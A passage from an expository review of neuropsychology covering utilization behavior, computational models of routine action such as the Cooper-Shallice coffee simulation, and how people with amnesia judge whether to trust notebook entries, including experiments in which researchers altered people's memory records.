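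Anarchic hand looks more like utilization behavior because the hand carries out complex, purposeful movements, but the patient disowns them. He may complain that the arm is moving by itself, and his other hand may struggle to undo what the first is doing. Some researchers call this alien hand. The review *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* uses that term and notes that patients may also feel that the hand isn't theirs. Iaccarino and colleagues suggest that clinicians rule out utilization behavior if the patient says he did not want to make the movement.

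Anarchic hand and utilization behavior may still be related. A patient called C.U. showed utilization behavior after a stroke damaged the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, on both sides of the brain. Boccardi and colleagues, who described the case in 2002, suggested that utilization behavior is a double anarchic hand. They think damage to the supplementary motor area removes the usual restraint on a neighboring area that responds to objects. That would explain why both hands reach for things, but not why people with one anarchic hand object to what it does while people with utilization behavior don't.

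### Testing a patient who is busy with something else

If a doctor silently holds out a glass, a patient could reasonably assume he is meant to take it. Doctors often ask hospital patients to do odd things, so a patient who drinks from the glass may only be trying to cooperate. Lhermitte's procedure can't show whether a patient is responding to the object or to the person offering it.

In *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) tried to avoid suggesting to their patient that he should use the objects around him. He had damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes. They gave him other tasks and left irrelevant objects nearby, off to one side, without drawing his attention to them. He still picked them up and used them, most often in the brief intervals between tasks. During the tasks, he did so more when he had to listen and speak than when he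 had to use his eyes and hands.

This pattern is easier to explain if an object has its strongest effect when the hands are free. It would be hard to explain if the patient thought the objects were part of the test, because the researchers had just told him to do something else. Shallice and colleagues interpreted the pattern using the supervisory system model, in which a control process strengthens or suppresses learned routines to fit the current goal.

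They called this form of the behavior incidental, as opposed to the induced form, in which the patient uses objects only when someone presents them the way Lhermitte did. They also graded what patients do with an object, from toying to complex toying to a coherent activity. The grades matter because many healthy people fiddle with a pen during a long interview.

The experiment makes it much less likely that this man used the objects because he thought he was expected to. It does not rule that out, because psychologists had arranged the room and a patient might wonder during a pause whether he should do something with the objects. The experiment also does not show how many other patients are like him.

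### How common it is

Lhermitte considered the sign a reliable and frequent mark of frontal lobe disease. In 1986 he, Pillon and Serdaru published a study of imitation and utilization in 75 patients. In *Imitation and utilisation behaviour* (1996), De Renzi, Cavalleri and Facchini tested the claim on 78 people with damage to a limited part of the brain, 52 of whom had frontal lobe damage. In two separate sessions, they made gestures in front of each person and presented a set of objects. They found imitation in 39% of the frontal patients but utilization in only two people, both with frontal damage.

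In *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena*, Lagarde, Valabrègue and colleagues (2013) found a similar result in degenerative disease. They examined 18 people with behavioral frontotemporal dementia and 21 with progressive supranuclear palsy, a movement disorder that also impairs the frontal lobes. Grasping and imitation appeared in 34 of the 39, but only two people showed utilization behavior.

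In 2010, Besnard and colleagues introduced a third method, in which they asked patients to describe how they would do an everyday activity. While the patient was talking, the examiner suddenly uncovered objects that belonged to the activity in one condition and did not in another. The researchers reasoned that describing an action and seeing an object for it would together make the patient more likely to act. In *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena* (2011), Besnard, Allain and colleagues then used all three methods with the same 60 patients, half of whom had frontal damage.

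The table gives the number of people who showed utilization behavior in each study.

| Researchers | People tested | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Renzi and colleagues | 52 with frontal damage | Examiner presents objects | 2 (4%) |
| Besnard and colleagues | 30 with frontal damage | Objects nearby during another task | 0 |
| Besnard and colleagues | The same 30 | Examiner presents objects | 3 (10%) |
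| Besnard and colleagues | The same 30 | Examiner uncovers objects while the patient describes an activity | 12 (40%) |
| Lagarde and colleagues | 39 with degenerative disease | Examiner puts objects within reach without comment | 2 (5%) |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 32 with early frontotemporal dementia | Examiner puts objects within reach without comment | 5 (16%) |

The method clearly affects the rate, which ranged from zero to 40% among the same 30 people. It is less clear why De Renzi and colleagues rarely saw a sign that Lhermitte considered frequent, since both presented objects to people with frontal damage. They may have differed in how much handling they counted as use, or in how impaired their patients were.

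Severity probably explains some of the variation in how often studies find utilization behavior in frontotemporal dementia. Ghosh and Dutt reported it in 80% of people with the disease in 2010 and, with colleagues, in 78% two years later, with 66% showing the incidental form. They found none in people with Alzheimer's disease. Flanagan and colleagues point out that their own patients were at a very mild stage and scored much higher on a standard screening test. Ghosh's team also used histories from patients' carers. Carers report utilization behavior more often than clinicians see it, perhaps because a kitchen contains more familiar objects than a clinic and carers watch for many more hours. But severity can't explain all of the variation, since Bathgate and colleagues never saw the behavior in frontotemporal dementia.

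The behavior also occurs in people without a known frontal injury. Lhermitte examined 60 patients on a psychiatric ward and found imitation, utilization or both in 18 who had major depression. In another study, boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used objects more often and more quickly than other boys. Handling things without a reason is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a clinician who sees it once can't conclude that the frontal lobes are damaged.

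### Where the damage lies

In 1983 Lhermitte suspected that this behavior came from damage to the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes, and perhaps to the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. The man in the 1989 experiment had damage in roughly the same part of the frontal lobes, and Besnard and colleagues also linked environmental dependency to that part, particularly on the right. But C.U.'s damage was higher up, on the inner surface, and a 72-year-old man described by Ishihara and colleagues had damage to the white matter, which connects brain regions, beneath the upper part of the left frontal lobe.

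Utilization behavior can also follow a stroke in the thalamus, a relay deep in the middle of the brain. *"Frontal lobe" utilization behavior associated with paramedian thalamic infarction* (Eslinger, Warner and colleagues, 1991) describes one such case. Hashimoto and colleagues reported another in 1995, after a stroke in the right thalamus. Eslinger and colleagues suggest that the thalamus and the frontal lobes work together when a person has to hold back a response and monitor what they are doing.

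The caudate nucleus and the thalamus both have strong connections with the frontal lobes, so these cases are compatible with disruption of a single network. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that losing one particular area of frontal cortex always produces the behavior. De Renzi and colleagues found that imitation occurred mainly after damage to the inner and outer surfaces of the frontal lobes, whereas Lhermitte had thought it always accompanied damage lower in the frontal lobes. They found neither imitation nor object-triggered action after damage to the cortex in the back half of the brain. Three people without frontal damage did imitate, and all three had damage deep in the brain.

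Imitation and grasping may also depend on different parts of the network. Lagarde and colleagues compared patients' scores with the density of grey matter in brain scans. Grasping was related to density in the upper right frontal lobe and the lower temporal lobes, while imitation was related to density in a different set of areas that included the right insula, a fold beneath the surface of the brain. Only two people showed utilization, too few to learn much about where in the brain that behavior arises.

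### Do patients misread the examiner?

Besnard and colleagues found that frontal patients who used objects or imitated did no worse on tests of executive function than other frontal patients, apart from a difference in how long they took on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of words that spell other colors. This gives little support to the idea that utilization behavior is a failure of control, since patients with such a failure should do badly on these tests.

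One proposal is that the patients misunderstand what the examiner wants because they have trouble with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and intend. A patient who sees a doctor put a glass in front of him or clap her hands would mistake the action for a request. This explains imitation more naturally than a theory about learned routines does, since a patient may copy gestures he has never practiced.

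This explanation also fits the numbers from the three methods. Nobody used objects left nearby during another task, a few people used objects the examiner presented, and many more used objects the examiner uncovered during a conversation about using such things. A patient who is explaining how he makes coffee when a cup appears might well think the examiner wants a demonstration. Besnard and colleagues designed the conversation method for a different reason, but the result doesn't favor their reasoning over this explanation.

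The lack of a link with executive tests is weaker evidence. The patients who failed Shallice and Burgess's errands test had also done well on most standard tests. A control problem that appears only when nobody is directing the patient could easily go undetected when an examiner gives the instructions.

Direct tests have so far not supported the social explanation. Two small studies by Besnard's team in 2016 found no relation between environmental dependency and theory of mind. In the first, only four patients showed the behavior and only one of them had a theory of mind deficit, so the study had little chance of finding a relation. The tasks may also have been unsuitable. In one task, people saw a cartoon of a character doing something, such as sawing through prison bars, and chose the picture that showed what he would do next. In the other, they judged emotions from photographs of eyes.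 Flanagan and colleagues object that neither task involves people interacting with one another.

Flanagan and colleagues used short stories in which one character says something tactless to another. Patients had to say whether the remark was intentional and how the victim would feel. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to search for the combination of scores that best predicted each behavior, choosing from the social score from this test and 11 executive and attention scores. The social score and three executive scores helped to predict imitation. None of the scores predicted utilization, but only five people showed it, so the study was unlikely to find a predictor.

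The imitation result may not hold in other patients, because choosing among 12 scores in 32 people makes it easy to find a combination that fits this group by luck. Two of the executive scores came from the same card-sorting test, one counting successes and the other errors, yet in the final combination both related to imitation in the same direction. So the findings can't just mean that patients with worse executive function imitate more. Some patients may also have imitated because clinicians had already asked them to copy gestures and repeat words in other tests, and they assumed the copying was still going on.

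Incidental cases are the main difficulty for the social explanation of utilization behavior. Nobody had offered the objects to the man in the 1989 experiment, and he had other instructions to follow. Carers' reports also count against it, because most of what happens at home is not a test. Misreading the examiner may well explain some induced cases and much imitation, especially in people who stop as soon as they are told to, but it doesn't explain why a patient would turn from a task he has just heard described to an object at the edge of the table.

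### What the patients still know and intend

People with utilization behavior competently perform whole actions when there is no reason to, which takes a fair amount of knowledge. Iaccarino and colleagues give the example of a patient who hangs a picture, taking measurements, picking up the hammer and carrying out every other step correctly. They contrast this with action disorganization syndrome, in which people make mistakes within familiar routines, such as reaching for the butter while making coffee or putting the pot on the stove without water.

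Most patients can also take in an instruction to stop, at least for a while. Four of the five people who used objects in the study by Flanagan and colleagues stopped when the clinician told them to. The fifth stopped briefly, then started again. Starting again was more common with imitation, where eight of 13 people did so. Flanagan and colleagues don't report whether those eight could still repeat the instruction. If they could, they resembled Baddeley's patient with the scissors, who knew he was not supposed to cut the string. If they couldn't, poor memory, which some people with frontotemporal dementia have, might be part of the problem.

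It is harder to say what these patients intend. *Cognition Behavior and the Frontal Lobes* claims that the environment drives patients' behavior even when they do not want it to. That describes anarchic hand better than patients who say they meant to put on the spectacles. But a patient's explanation doesn't prove he intended the action beforehand, because he may have thought of a reason only when asked. Frith and colleagues suggested in 2000 that people normally experience an action as intended when it matches their goal. A patient with no clear goal has nothing to compare the action with, so it doesn't feel wrong.

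A patient whose actions are too easily triggered by objects can still fail to do necessary things. Nakamura, Hayakawa and colleagues (2015), in *Occupational therapy from the acute stage for a patient with a frontal lobe lesion*, describe a woman in her late seventies who had shopped, knitted and enjoyed karaoke before a hemorrhage beneath the inner surface of her right frontal lobe. Afterwards, the things around her triggered actions, as in Lhermitte's patients, yet she needed help to start ordinary daily activities. Leaving the right objects in view would therefore have been an unreliable way to prompt those activities.

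## How goals and objects compete for control of action

A single fault can explain both problems of the woman with the frontal hemorrhage, even though they look like opposites. The explanation comes from a theory that Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed in *Attention to Action* to explain how healthy people do most things without thinking about them, and why they sometimes do the wrong thing.

### Schemas and the supervisory system

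A schema is a learned routine, such as combing hair or braking a car. In the model, each schema has a level of activation and runs when that level passes a threshold. Some of the activation comes from larger schemas. When someone sets out to drive, the driving schema activates the schemas for steering, braking and changing gear, so that they are all ready. A schema also gains activation from the surroundings, and it gains more the better they match its trigger conditions. A red light, for example, activates the braking schema further, which makes the driver more likely to brake at the right moment.

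Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental resources inhibit each other. Norman and Shallice call this contention scheduling. It magnifies small differences in activation, so two incompatible schemas rarely run at once. A well-practiced task in familiar surroundings needs no other control.

Other situations need the supervisory system, including planning, dealing with an unexpected error, doing something new or dangerous, and resisting a habit or temptation. This system can raise or lower the activation of schemas but can't select an action directly, and its effect ends when attention moves elsewhere. One of the two psychologists had decided not to take another bite of a very rich cake, but took one when his attention briefly lapsed.

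If frontal damage weakens the supervisory system, the model predicts two problems. When one schema is much more active than the rest, the patient gets stuck on it, like frontal patients who keep sorting cards by an old rule after the examiner says it is wrong. When several schemas are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings determine which one takes control, and the patient is easily distracted. Both problems are common after frontal damage. However, the 1980 theory was entirely verbal, so nobody could check whether a system that worked this way could carry out a routine task such as making a cup of coffee.

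### The coffee simulation

Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, wrote a computer program to study how goals and objects compete for control of action. Its simulated breakfast tray held 13 objects, including a mug of hot water, packets of coffee, sugar and salt, a milk carton and a bowl of cereal. The program had 22 schemas, from making instant coffee to simple actions such as picking up, tearing and pouring. Each schema had a goal, and the larger ones also had lists of smaller goals, which the program ticked off as it achieved them.

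On every processing cycle, the program updated the activation of each schema:

new activation = σ(P × σ⁻¹(old activation) + net input)

net input = c × [s × self + (1 − s) × rivals] + (1 − c) × [k × goals + (1 − k) × objects] + noise

The four main inputs are as follows.

- Goals: this is 1 if the supervisory system directly triggers the schema's goal. Otherwise it is the activation of the larger schema that is running, divided by the number of smaller goals on its list. It is zero if no larger schema is running or an earlier step is still missing.
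- Objects: this depends on how far the activation of relevant objects, and of the hands, is above its resting level.
- Self: a schema's own activation helps to keep it going. This input turns negative once the schema has achieved all its smaller goals, which makes way for the next one.
- Rivals: competing schemas reduce activation when they are above their own resting level.

The function σ, with inverse σ⁻¹, is an S-shaped curve that keeps activation between 0 and 1 and returns the resting level, 0.10, when its input is zero. P, set at 0.80, makes activation fade gradually from one cycle to the next. The weights c, s and k lie between 0 and 1, and a schema runs when its activation exceeds 0.60.

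The most important weight is k, which sets the balance between goals and objects. Because their shares add up to one, reducing the influence of goals increases the influence of objects. Schemas and the objects they use also activate each other. If this mutual activation grows unchecked, an irrelevant object can divert action from the task.

With suitable settings, the program made coffee in 12 actions. It sometimes added the milk before the sugar and sometimes after, as people do. The supervisory system did little more than start the task. Cooper later added a simple working memory and inference system so that the model could attempt the card-sorting test (*Extending the contention scheduling model of routine action selection*, 2009).

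### An illustrative example

A much simpler rule is enough to compare forgetting with poor control. The numbers in this example are invented.

Activation = (control weight × goal support) + (0.5 × object support)

The schema with the highest activation runs if that activation is above 0.4. Suppose a man means to sign a form that is lying next to a comb. Signing has a goal support of 0.8 but an object support of only 0.2, because a form on a table is easy to ignore. Combing has an object support of 1.2 from the comb, but a goal support of −0.5 because the man's supervisory system inhibits combing his hair at a desk. The control weight is how strongly his goals influence what he does.

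| Situation | Signing | Combing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control weight 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Signs |
| Control weight 1, goal forgotten | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Control weight 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.5 | Combs his hair |
| Goal forgotten, with a pager | 0.6 | 0.1 | Signs |
| Control weight 0.2, with a pager | 0.76 | 0.5 | Signs |

In the second row, the man has forgotten the form, so the goal support for signing is zero. His restraint about combing remains, as it might in someone with amnesia and good executive function. In the third row, he remembers the form, but his goals have little influence, so he uses the comb.

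The pager raises the object support for signing from 0.2 to 1.2, the same value the comb has for combing. A reminder and a distraction therefore work through the same term in the rule. Both are external objects that make an action more likely, and they differ only in whether the person wants to do it.

A reminder must also be strong enough to outweigh distractions. A fainter cue that raised the object support for signing to 0.6 would fail in both cases. The forgetful man would still do nothing, and the man with poor control would comb his hair, by 0.5 to 0.46. This may partly explain why R.P. responded better to a noisy pager than to a paper checklist. Someone with both problems would sign when the pager went off, but only by 0.6 to 0.5, so a slightly more tempting object could override the reminder.

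Removing the comb would not be enough to make the man with poor control sign. Signing would still be at 0.26, below the threshold, so he would do nothing. The woman with the hemorrhage may have had a similar problem, with objects triggering unwanted actions while her own intentions were too weak to start the ones she needed.

A content-free cue, such as a tone, might work by raising the control weight instead. If the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.5, signing would win by 0.5 to 0.35. But if the man had forgotten the form, signing would stay at 0.1 at any control weight. This fits the Hotel Test, in which tones helped people who could remember the instructions.

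A real pager could also restore goal support, which the example leaves out, because a message such as "sign the form" tells a forgetful person what the goal is. That would not explain why the pager helped R.P., who already knew her goals. The result for the forgetful man also depends on his restraint. If he lost that along with the goal, combing would reach 0.6 and the pager could at most produce a tie.

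### Errors after simulated damage

Cooper and Shallice ran the coffee task 50 times at each value of k, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also changed other settings, some to imitate brain damage and others tiredness or distraction in healthy people. The table gives typical results.

| Change to the program | Result |
|---|---|
| k between 0.65 and 0.75 | Used one wrong object, such as the sugar packet instead of the milk carton |
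| k between 0.35 and 0.50 | Completed some parts of the task and otherwise toyed with objects |
| k below 0.35 | Picked up and put down an object repeatedly, without making coffee |
| Schemas activated themselves too strongly | Drank from the sugar bowl before making coffee, or poured from the same sugar packet twice |
| Goals and objects both had too little influence | Opened the milk and put it down without pouring |
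| Schemas activated the objects they needed too weakly, and noise was high | Poured cereal into the mug |
| Schemas activated themselves too weakly | Took about 12 times as long to begin |

The program made no errors when k was between 0.75 and 0.95. At the lowest values of k, it behaved like the man in the 1989 experiment on utilization behavior. But as k rose from 0.50 to about 0.57, the program got worse again, until none of its actions helped to make the coffee. This decline is hard to interpret as a prediction about patients and may be a quirk of the program.

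The last row of the table is about starting an action, the step at which R.P. often failed. People with Parkinson's disease can be very slow to start moving but then continue at a fairly normal speed. When Cooper and Shallice reduced the self-activation of schemas, the program's first action came after 1,439 cycles instead of 113, while the rest of the task took 445 cycles instead of 390. The delay disappeared when the program had to add the coffee first, because fewer schemas were competing. The model therefore predicts that people with Parkinson's will start more easily when they have fewer options.

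### Slips by healthy people

The psychologist James Reason asked 35 healthy people to keep a diary of actions that did not go as planned. Each reported just under one slip a day. Someone might put shaving cream on a toothbrush, or pour water into a teapot without adding tea. One person went to the garage to drive to work but put on gardening boots and a jacket instead.

That last kind of slip is called a capture error. The wrong routine is well practiced and usually starts in the same place as the right one, so the surroundings trigger both. People in Reason's research typically rated their distraction during a slip at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. This also fits the model, because a distracted person's supervisory system is occupied with something else. In the terms of the earlier example, the person in the garage temporarily had a low control weight.

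This evidence has limits. People can record only the slips they notice, and they may assume afterwards that they must have been distracted. The simulation could reproduce the main kinds of slip, but different kinds often needed different changes to its settings. It shows that this sort of system can make human-like mistakes, but not that people make them for the same reasons.

Myrna Schwartz and colleagues found a problem with the original theory's claim that slips result from a loss of supervision. Slips usually happen during routine tasks, which are supposed to need no supervision. Schwartz's group argued that the routine system must have its own goals and that these can lose their influence over actions. Cooper and Shallice agreed that goals were needed and built them into their network of schemas. A low value of k therefore represents a fault in the routine system and doesn't necessarily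 mean that the supervisory system has failed.

### Patients who disorganize routine tasks

Schwartz and colleagues filmed H.H., a man with action disorganization syndrome, during 28 hospital breakfasts. He had damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, mainly the right. Although he could recognize objects, he put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each. At first, about 80% of his actions while making coffee did not contribute to the next step. This fell to 20% as he recovered.

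The program behaved most like H.H. when k was between 0.60 and 0.62. Its number of actions varied widely from one attempt to the next, as H.H.'s did, and a similar share of its actions had no purpose. This supports Schwartz's idea that weak control by goals causes the disorder. But H.H. often used the wrong object or put things in the wrong place, and the program rarely made these errors when Cooper and Shallice changed only k.

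They suggest two reasons. H.H. was eating a whole breakfast, so thoughts of oatmeal and toast could have interfered with making the coffee, while the program had only coffee to make. Or he may have had a second fault, in the way schemas activate the objects they need. Both are possible, but adding a second fault makes it easier to fit the model to almost any patient. Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living*, later treated weak goals as only one of three hypotheses, another being a more general disturbance of schema activation.

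Two patients whom Humphreys and Forde described in 1998 are harder to explain with the model. While wrapping a gift, H.G. cut piece after piece of tape. F.K. tended to return to a completed step, such as adding milk to a cup of tea a second time. The program could get stuck on one action like H.G., but it never went back to an earlier part of the task as F.K. did, because it kept each smaller goal marked as done until the whole schema ended. To imitate F.K., the program would need to lose its record of what it had done.

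Such errors can also follow damage outside the frontal lobes. *Order and disorder in everyday action* (Cooper, 2002) reviewed theories about patients who make them after damage to the frontal lobes, to the area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, or to both. A patient who pours orange juice into coffee may therefore have a different underlying problem from one who remembers a goal but doesn't act on it.

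### A network without separate goals

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, propose that routine actions need no separate schemas or goals. Their model, a recurrent neural network, receives information about the surroundings, passes it through a layer of internal units and produces the next action. The internal units also receive their own previous state, so what the network has already done can affect what it does next. Its knowledge of a task such as making coffee is spread across the connections between units, which are adjusted during training, and no single unit represents the task.

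One reason for this design is that some routines depend on context. Botvinick and Plaut imagine a waiter who serves coffee to three regular customers, one who takes no sugar, one who takes one scoop and one who takes two. A single schema for adding sugar can't produce the right amount for each customer, but three separate schemas would not capture how much the routines have in common. A network whose next action depends on its whole internal state can represent them as variations of one routine.

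They also object that Cooper and Shallice built the schemas and their order into the program by hand. To learn separate schemas, a system would have to detect where one routine ends and the next begins, but it may not be able to detect those boundaries until it has learned the routines. The 2000 simulation also did not explain how the brain holds back a step until the previous one is complete.

Among people with action disorganization syndrome, those who make more errors overall tend to have a higher proportion of omissions. The simulation also did not reproduce this pattern, and without extra mechanisms it could not repeat an earlier part of a task, as F.K. did. In Botvinick and Plaut's network, disrupting the internal state produced errors similar to those of both healthy people and patients. This explains the errors more simply than a different fault for each kind.

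Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) repeatedly interrupted people as they made coffee, to test a prediction about how slips depend on the timing of a distraction, in particular whether it comes at the end of a subtask. The results confirmed the prediction and supported some models more than others. Confirming a prediction is better evidence for a model than reproducing errors that researchers already knew about.

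Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with new simulations and a defense of separate goals and schemas. They argue that goals and schemas help cause behavior, whereas their rivals treat them only as descriptions of what the network does. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* raises the related objection that the 2004 network can't explain how people direct their actions toward goals. It also calls the network's way of learning implausible and proposes learning from rewards instead.

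Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) point out in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities* that earlier models lacked either a way to learn or a connection to deliberate control, and they designed their recurrent network to have both. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances. Their next step depended on more than which steps had usually gone together, so a model that learns only those associations is incomplete.

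The need for some kind of goal is clearest when an intention is new. A person told once to sign a form at three o'clock has plenty of practice at signing, but none at signing that form at that time. Something has to connect the instruction to the practiced action. A recurrent network might do this without a separate unit for the goal, but it would still need to retain the instruction until three o'clock or receive it again then.

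## Records that are wrong, distrusted or written by someone else

Suppose a man with amnesia opens his notebook and reads "sign the form", but doesn't remember writing it. Before he acts on the note, he has to decide whether to trust it, and he can't check it against his memory.

### Judging an entry by outward signs

People with amnesia can often work out what they no longer remember. An empty coffee cup suggests they have drunk the coffee, and a diary entry in their own handwriting suggests they were up and writing earlier. The neurologist Oliver Sacks notes in *The Abyss* (2007) that their guesses are usually plausible. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a markedly amnesic man in the 1930s who once said it must be Sunday because he was wearing a suit. This reasoning works for someone who wears a suit only on Sundays, but he would have got the day wrong if he had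 dressed for a funeral on a Wednesday.

The man with the notebook can reason in the same way. The handwriting is his, he always carries this notebook, and there is a form on the table. But handwriting shows only who wrote an entry, not why he wrote it or whether he has changed his mind since. A writer with Alzheimer's disease describes a related problem in the New Statesman (2025). He wrote down the names of characters in Georges Simenon's detective novels to follow the plots, then could not remember why he had done so.

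### Clive Wearing's diary

In March 1985 a herpes infection of the brain left the musician Clive Wearing, then in his mid-forties, with a memory span of seconds. He began keeping a journal, at first on scraps of paper. One day he wrote at 2:10 that he was properly awake this time, at 2:14 that he was finally awake, and at 2:35 that he was completely awake. He crossed out earlier entries or wrote new ones denying them, and soon filled hundreds of nearly identical pages.

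His wife, Deborah, says in a film published by Macmillan that he makes entries in a diary rather than keeping one. He feels compelled to record the moment of waking. Then he sees that he recorded the same thing two minutes earlier, decides that he was not really awake then, and crosses it out. According to The Isis (2012), a student magazine, he recognized the handwriting as his own but insisted that he had been unconscious when he wrote the entries.

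Unlike John Mills, who forgot that he had a notebook, Wearing used his constantly. When Sacks visited in 2005, the current volume was in its usual place by the washstand, and Wearing had filled scores of others. But the entries recorded a feeling and contained no plans, so an old entry only led him to write a new one.

It is not clear why he rejected them. Sacks suggests that Wearing forgot things too quickly to think. That may have been true early on, but by 1998, when the film was made, he could evidently draw a sensible conclusion from what was in front of him. When an interviewer asks him what month it is and tells him to look out of the window, he guesses March or April, and it is April. He also knows that he became ill in the mid-1980s.

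The difference may be that the view from the window contradicted nothing he felt, while the diary contradicted a powerful feeling that he had only just woken. Other people could not talk him out of such impressions either. Early in his illness, Deborah found him covering and uncovering a chocolate in his palm. He could feel that it had not moved, but each time he lifted his hand he saw a new chocolate. She told him it was the same one, but he insisted that it had changed.

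The feeling of having just woken does not always have this effect. Servais and colleagues report that two of their three patients found the experience peculiar, while the third, like Wearing, did not question it. Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur (2008), in *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness in amnesia*, consider delusion, impaired consciousness and a way of coping as explanations for such cases. Sacks suspected that Wearing had some frontal damage, which might have made him worse at checking his impressions against the evidence.

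The young woman with the hourly chime trusted her datebook even though her life had felt like a dream, and J.C. must have trusted his notes to have relied on them for so long. Severe amnesia therefore doesn't make people reject their own records. Even Wearing might not have rejected every kind of entry, since a dentist appointment on Thursday would not have conflicted with his belief that he had just woken up.

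### Acting on false memories

Unlike the man with the notebook, who has gaps in his memory, some patients have false memories. This is called confabulation. It can be as minor as a wrong answer in a memory test, but some patients act on their false memories, which the neurologist Armin Schnider calls behaviorally spontaneous confabulation. *Get real*, a study of how young adolescents keep track of reality, describes one of his cases. A retired psychiatrist was in the hospital after an artery at the front of her brain had burst, and she repeatedly tried to leave because she was convinced she had to meet her own patients. Other patients have set off by train for a job they held when they were young, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

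In some ways these patients are the reverse of R.P., because they pursue a goal with energy, but the goal is decades out of date. Schnider's explanation is that the brain normally checks whether each thought or memory that comes to mind relates to the present. He attributes this check to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, and tests it by showing a person a series of pictures and asking them to point out any that repeat. The same pictures then appear in a second series, and the person has to point out only the repeats within that series. Noticing that a picture looks familiar is enough in the first series, but in the second they all look familiar, so the person has to know which ones they have just seen. According to *Get real*, the task reliably distinguishes patients who confuse reality in this way from healthy people.

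Poor memory alone does not seem to cause the problem. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a review of this research, reports that the severity of patients' amnesia is only weakly related to how disoriented they are. K.C., for example, was severely amnesic but did not tend to confabulate. But *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several alternatives to Schnider's account, including a combination of amnesia and executive problems, a disturbed sense of time, and a wish to fill embarrassing gaps in memory.

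Contradicting these patients often fails. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, they feel certain they are right and strongly resist being told the truth. Being a patient in a hospital did not correct the psychiatrist's beliefs either, and she kept trying to leave. Sacks knew a man who, within a few minutes, mistook him for a customer in the man's delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor, and saw nothing wrong.

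A notebook may therefore be least useful to the people whose plans most need correcting. If the psychiatrist had read "You retired. You are here to recover" in her own handwriting, she would have had to choose between believing the note and believing a memory that felt real, and she might have decided that the note was out of date.

### Experiments with altered lists

Healthy people also have to decide whether to trust their notes, which psychologists call the endorsement problem. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, tested how well people notice when someone has tampered with a record. In the first experiment, 72 students listened to about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a file. They then counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds with the file out of sight. When the file came back, they used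 it to write down the words they had heard and rated how sure they were of each. After three lists like this, the researchers secretly added a word to the file for the fourth while the students were counting.

All 72 participants wrote down the extra word. On average, they were 79% confident they had heard it when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the real words. When the researchers said they might have added a word and asked which it was, 28% picked it out when it was in the middle and 53% when it was at the top. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time.

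Nineteen of the students wrote the extra word down but gave it a confidence of zero, so copying a word did not show that a student believed it. The third experiment, with 120 students, avoided this problem by asking directly whether each word had been on the original list. About 78% said that the extra word had been. They took longer to accept it than a real word, at least when it was in the middle of the list, so something about it may have seemed slightly wrong. The altered record also gave many of them a false memory. Later, without the file, nearly half still said that they had heard the extra word, while only 4% said so of completely new words.

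The same laboratory then tested whether a warning helps. In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) added a word to one list, told some people which word it was, and then added a word to the next list too. The table shows how many people accepted the added word each time.

| Group | First altered list | Second altered list |
|---|---|---|
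| 32 students, told after the first | 94% | 72% |
| 80 people online, told after the first | 78% | 41% |
| 80 people online, not told | 65% | 58% |

The online participants had to type out the words themselves and were told to leave out any they thought had not been on the list, so they couldn't accept a false word just by habitually answering yes. Those who knew about the tampering became better at spotting the extra word but were hardly less willing to accept a real one, so they had not simply stopped trusting the list. Even so, four in ten accepted a false entry minutes after learning that someone had tampered with the previous list.

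In a final experiment with 160 people, Pereira and colleagues told half that they would not get their list back, then gave it back anyway. In this group, 44% accepted the extra word, compared with 66% of the others. The group told not to expect the list had probably tried harder to memorize the words, though its unexpected return may also have made them suspicious.

None of these experiments tested people with amnesia, but the results suggest that people with amnesia would be easier to deceive. Healthy people caught the false word partly by remembering the real ones, which they had to do for less than a minute. A person with severe amnesia would also soon forget a warning. He could write it in the notebook, but he would then have to decide whether to trust that entry.

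One alternative is to secure the record itself. *Securely storing and sharing memory cues in memory augmentation systems* (2019) is about devices that automatically capture images to help people remember their past. It describes the risk that an attacker could change what someone remembers by adding, removing or altering the images, and presents a prototype camera platform designed to prevent this. Such a system can establish where an entry came from, but not whether it was a good idea or still applies.

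### Entries written by carers and staff

Most false entries in a patient's notebook probably come from mistakes and changes of plan rather than tampering. They are hard to notice when someone else wrote them. A pager message has no handwriting, so the wearer can't tell by looking at it whether he, his wife or a doctor asked for it.

Suppose a man with amnesia has a pager service remind him to take a tablet at six every evening. His doctor later tells him to stop taking it, but he forgets the conversation and nobody tells the pager service, so the message keeps arriving. A person with a good memory would notice the mistake, but to this man the message looks the same as it did when it was correct. The more reliably he follows his pager, the more likely he is to take a tablet he should not have. To prevent this, someone has to be responsible for deleting old messages, and each message needs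 a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

Consent is also harder to establish when the person forgets giving it. If a man's wife adds a message about phoning his sister every Sunday, he can't tell later whether he agreed to it or never heard of it. A record of who asked for the message and why would help him judge, and so would asking him again from time to time. K.C.'s choices about money suggest that a person with severe amnesia can have settled preferences. If a man gives the same answer in several conversations he doesn't remember, it is reasonable to treat that answer as his own view.

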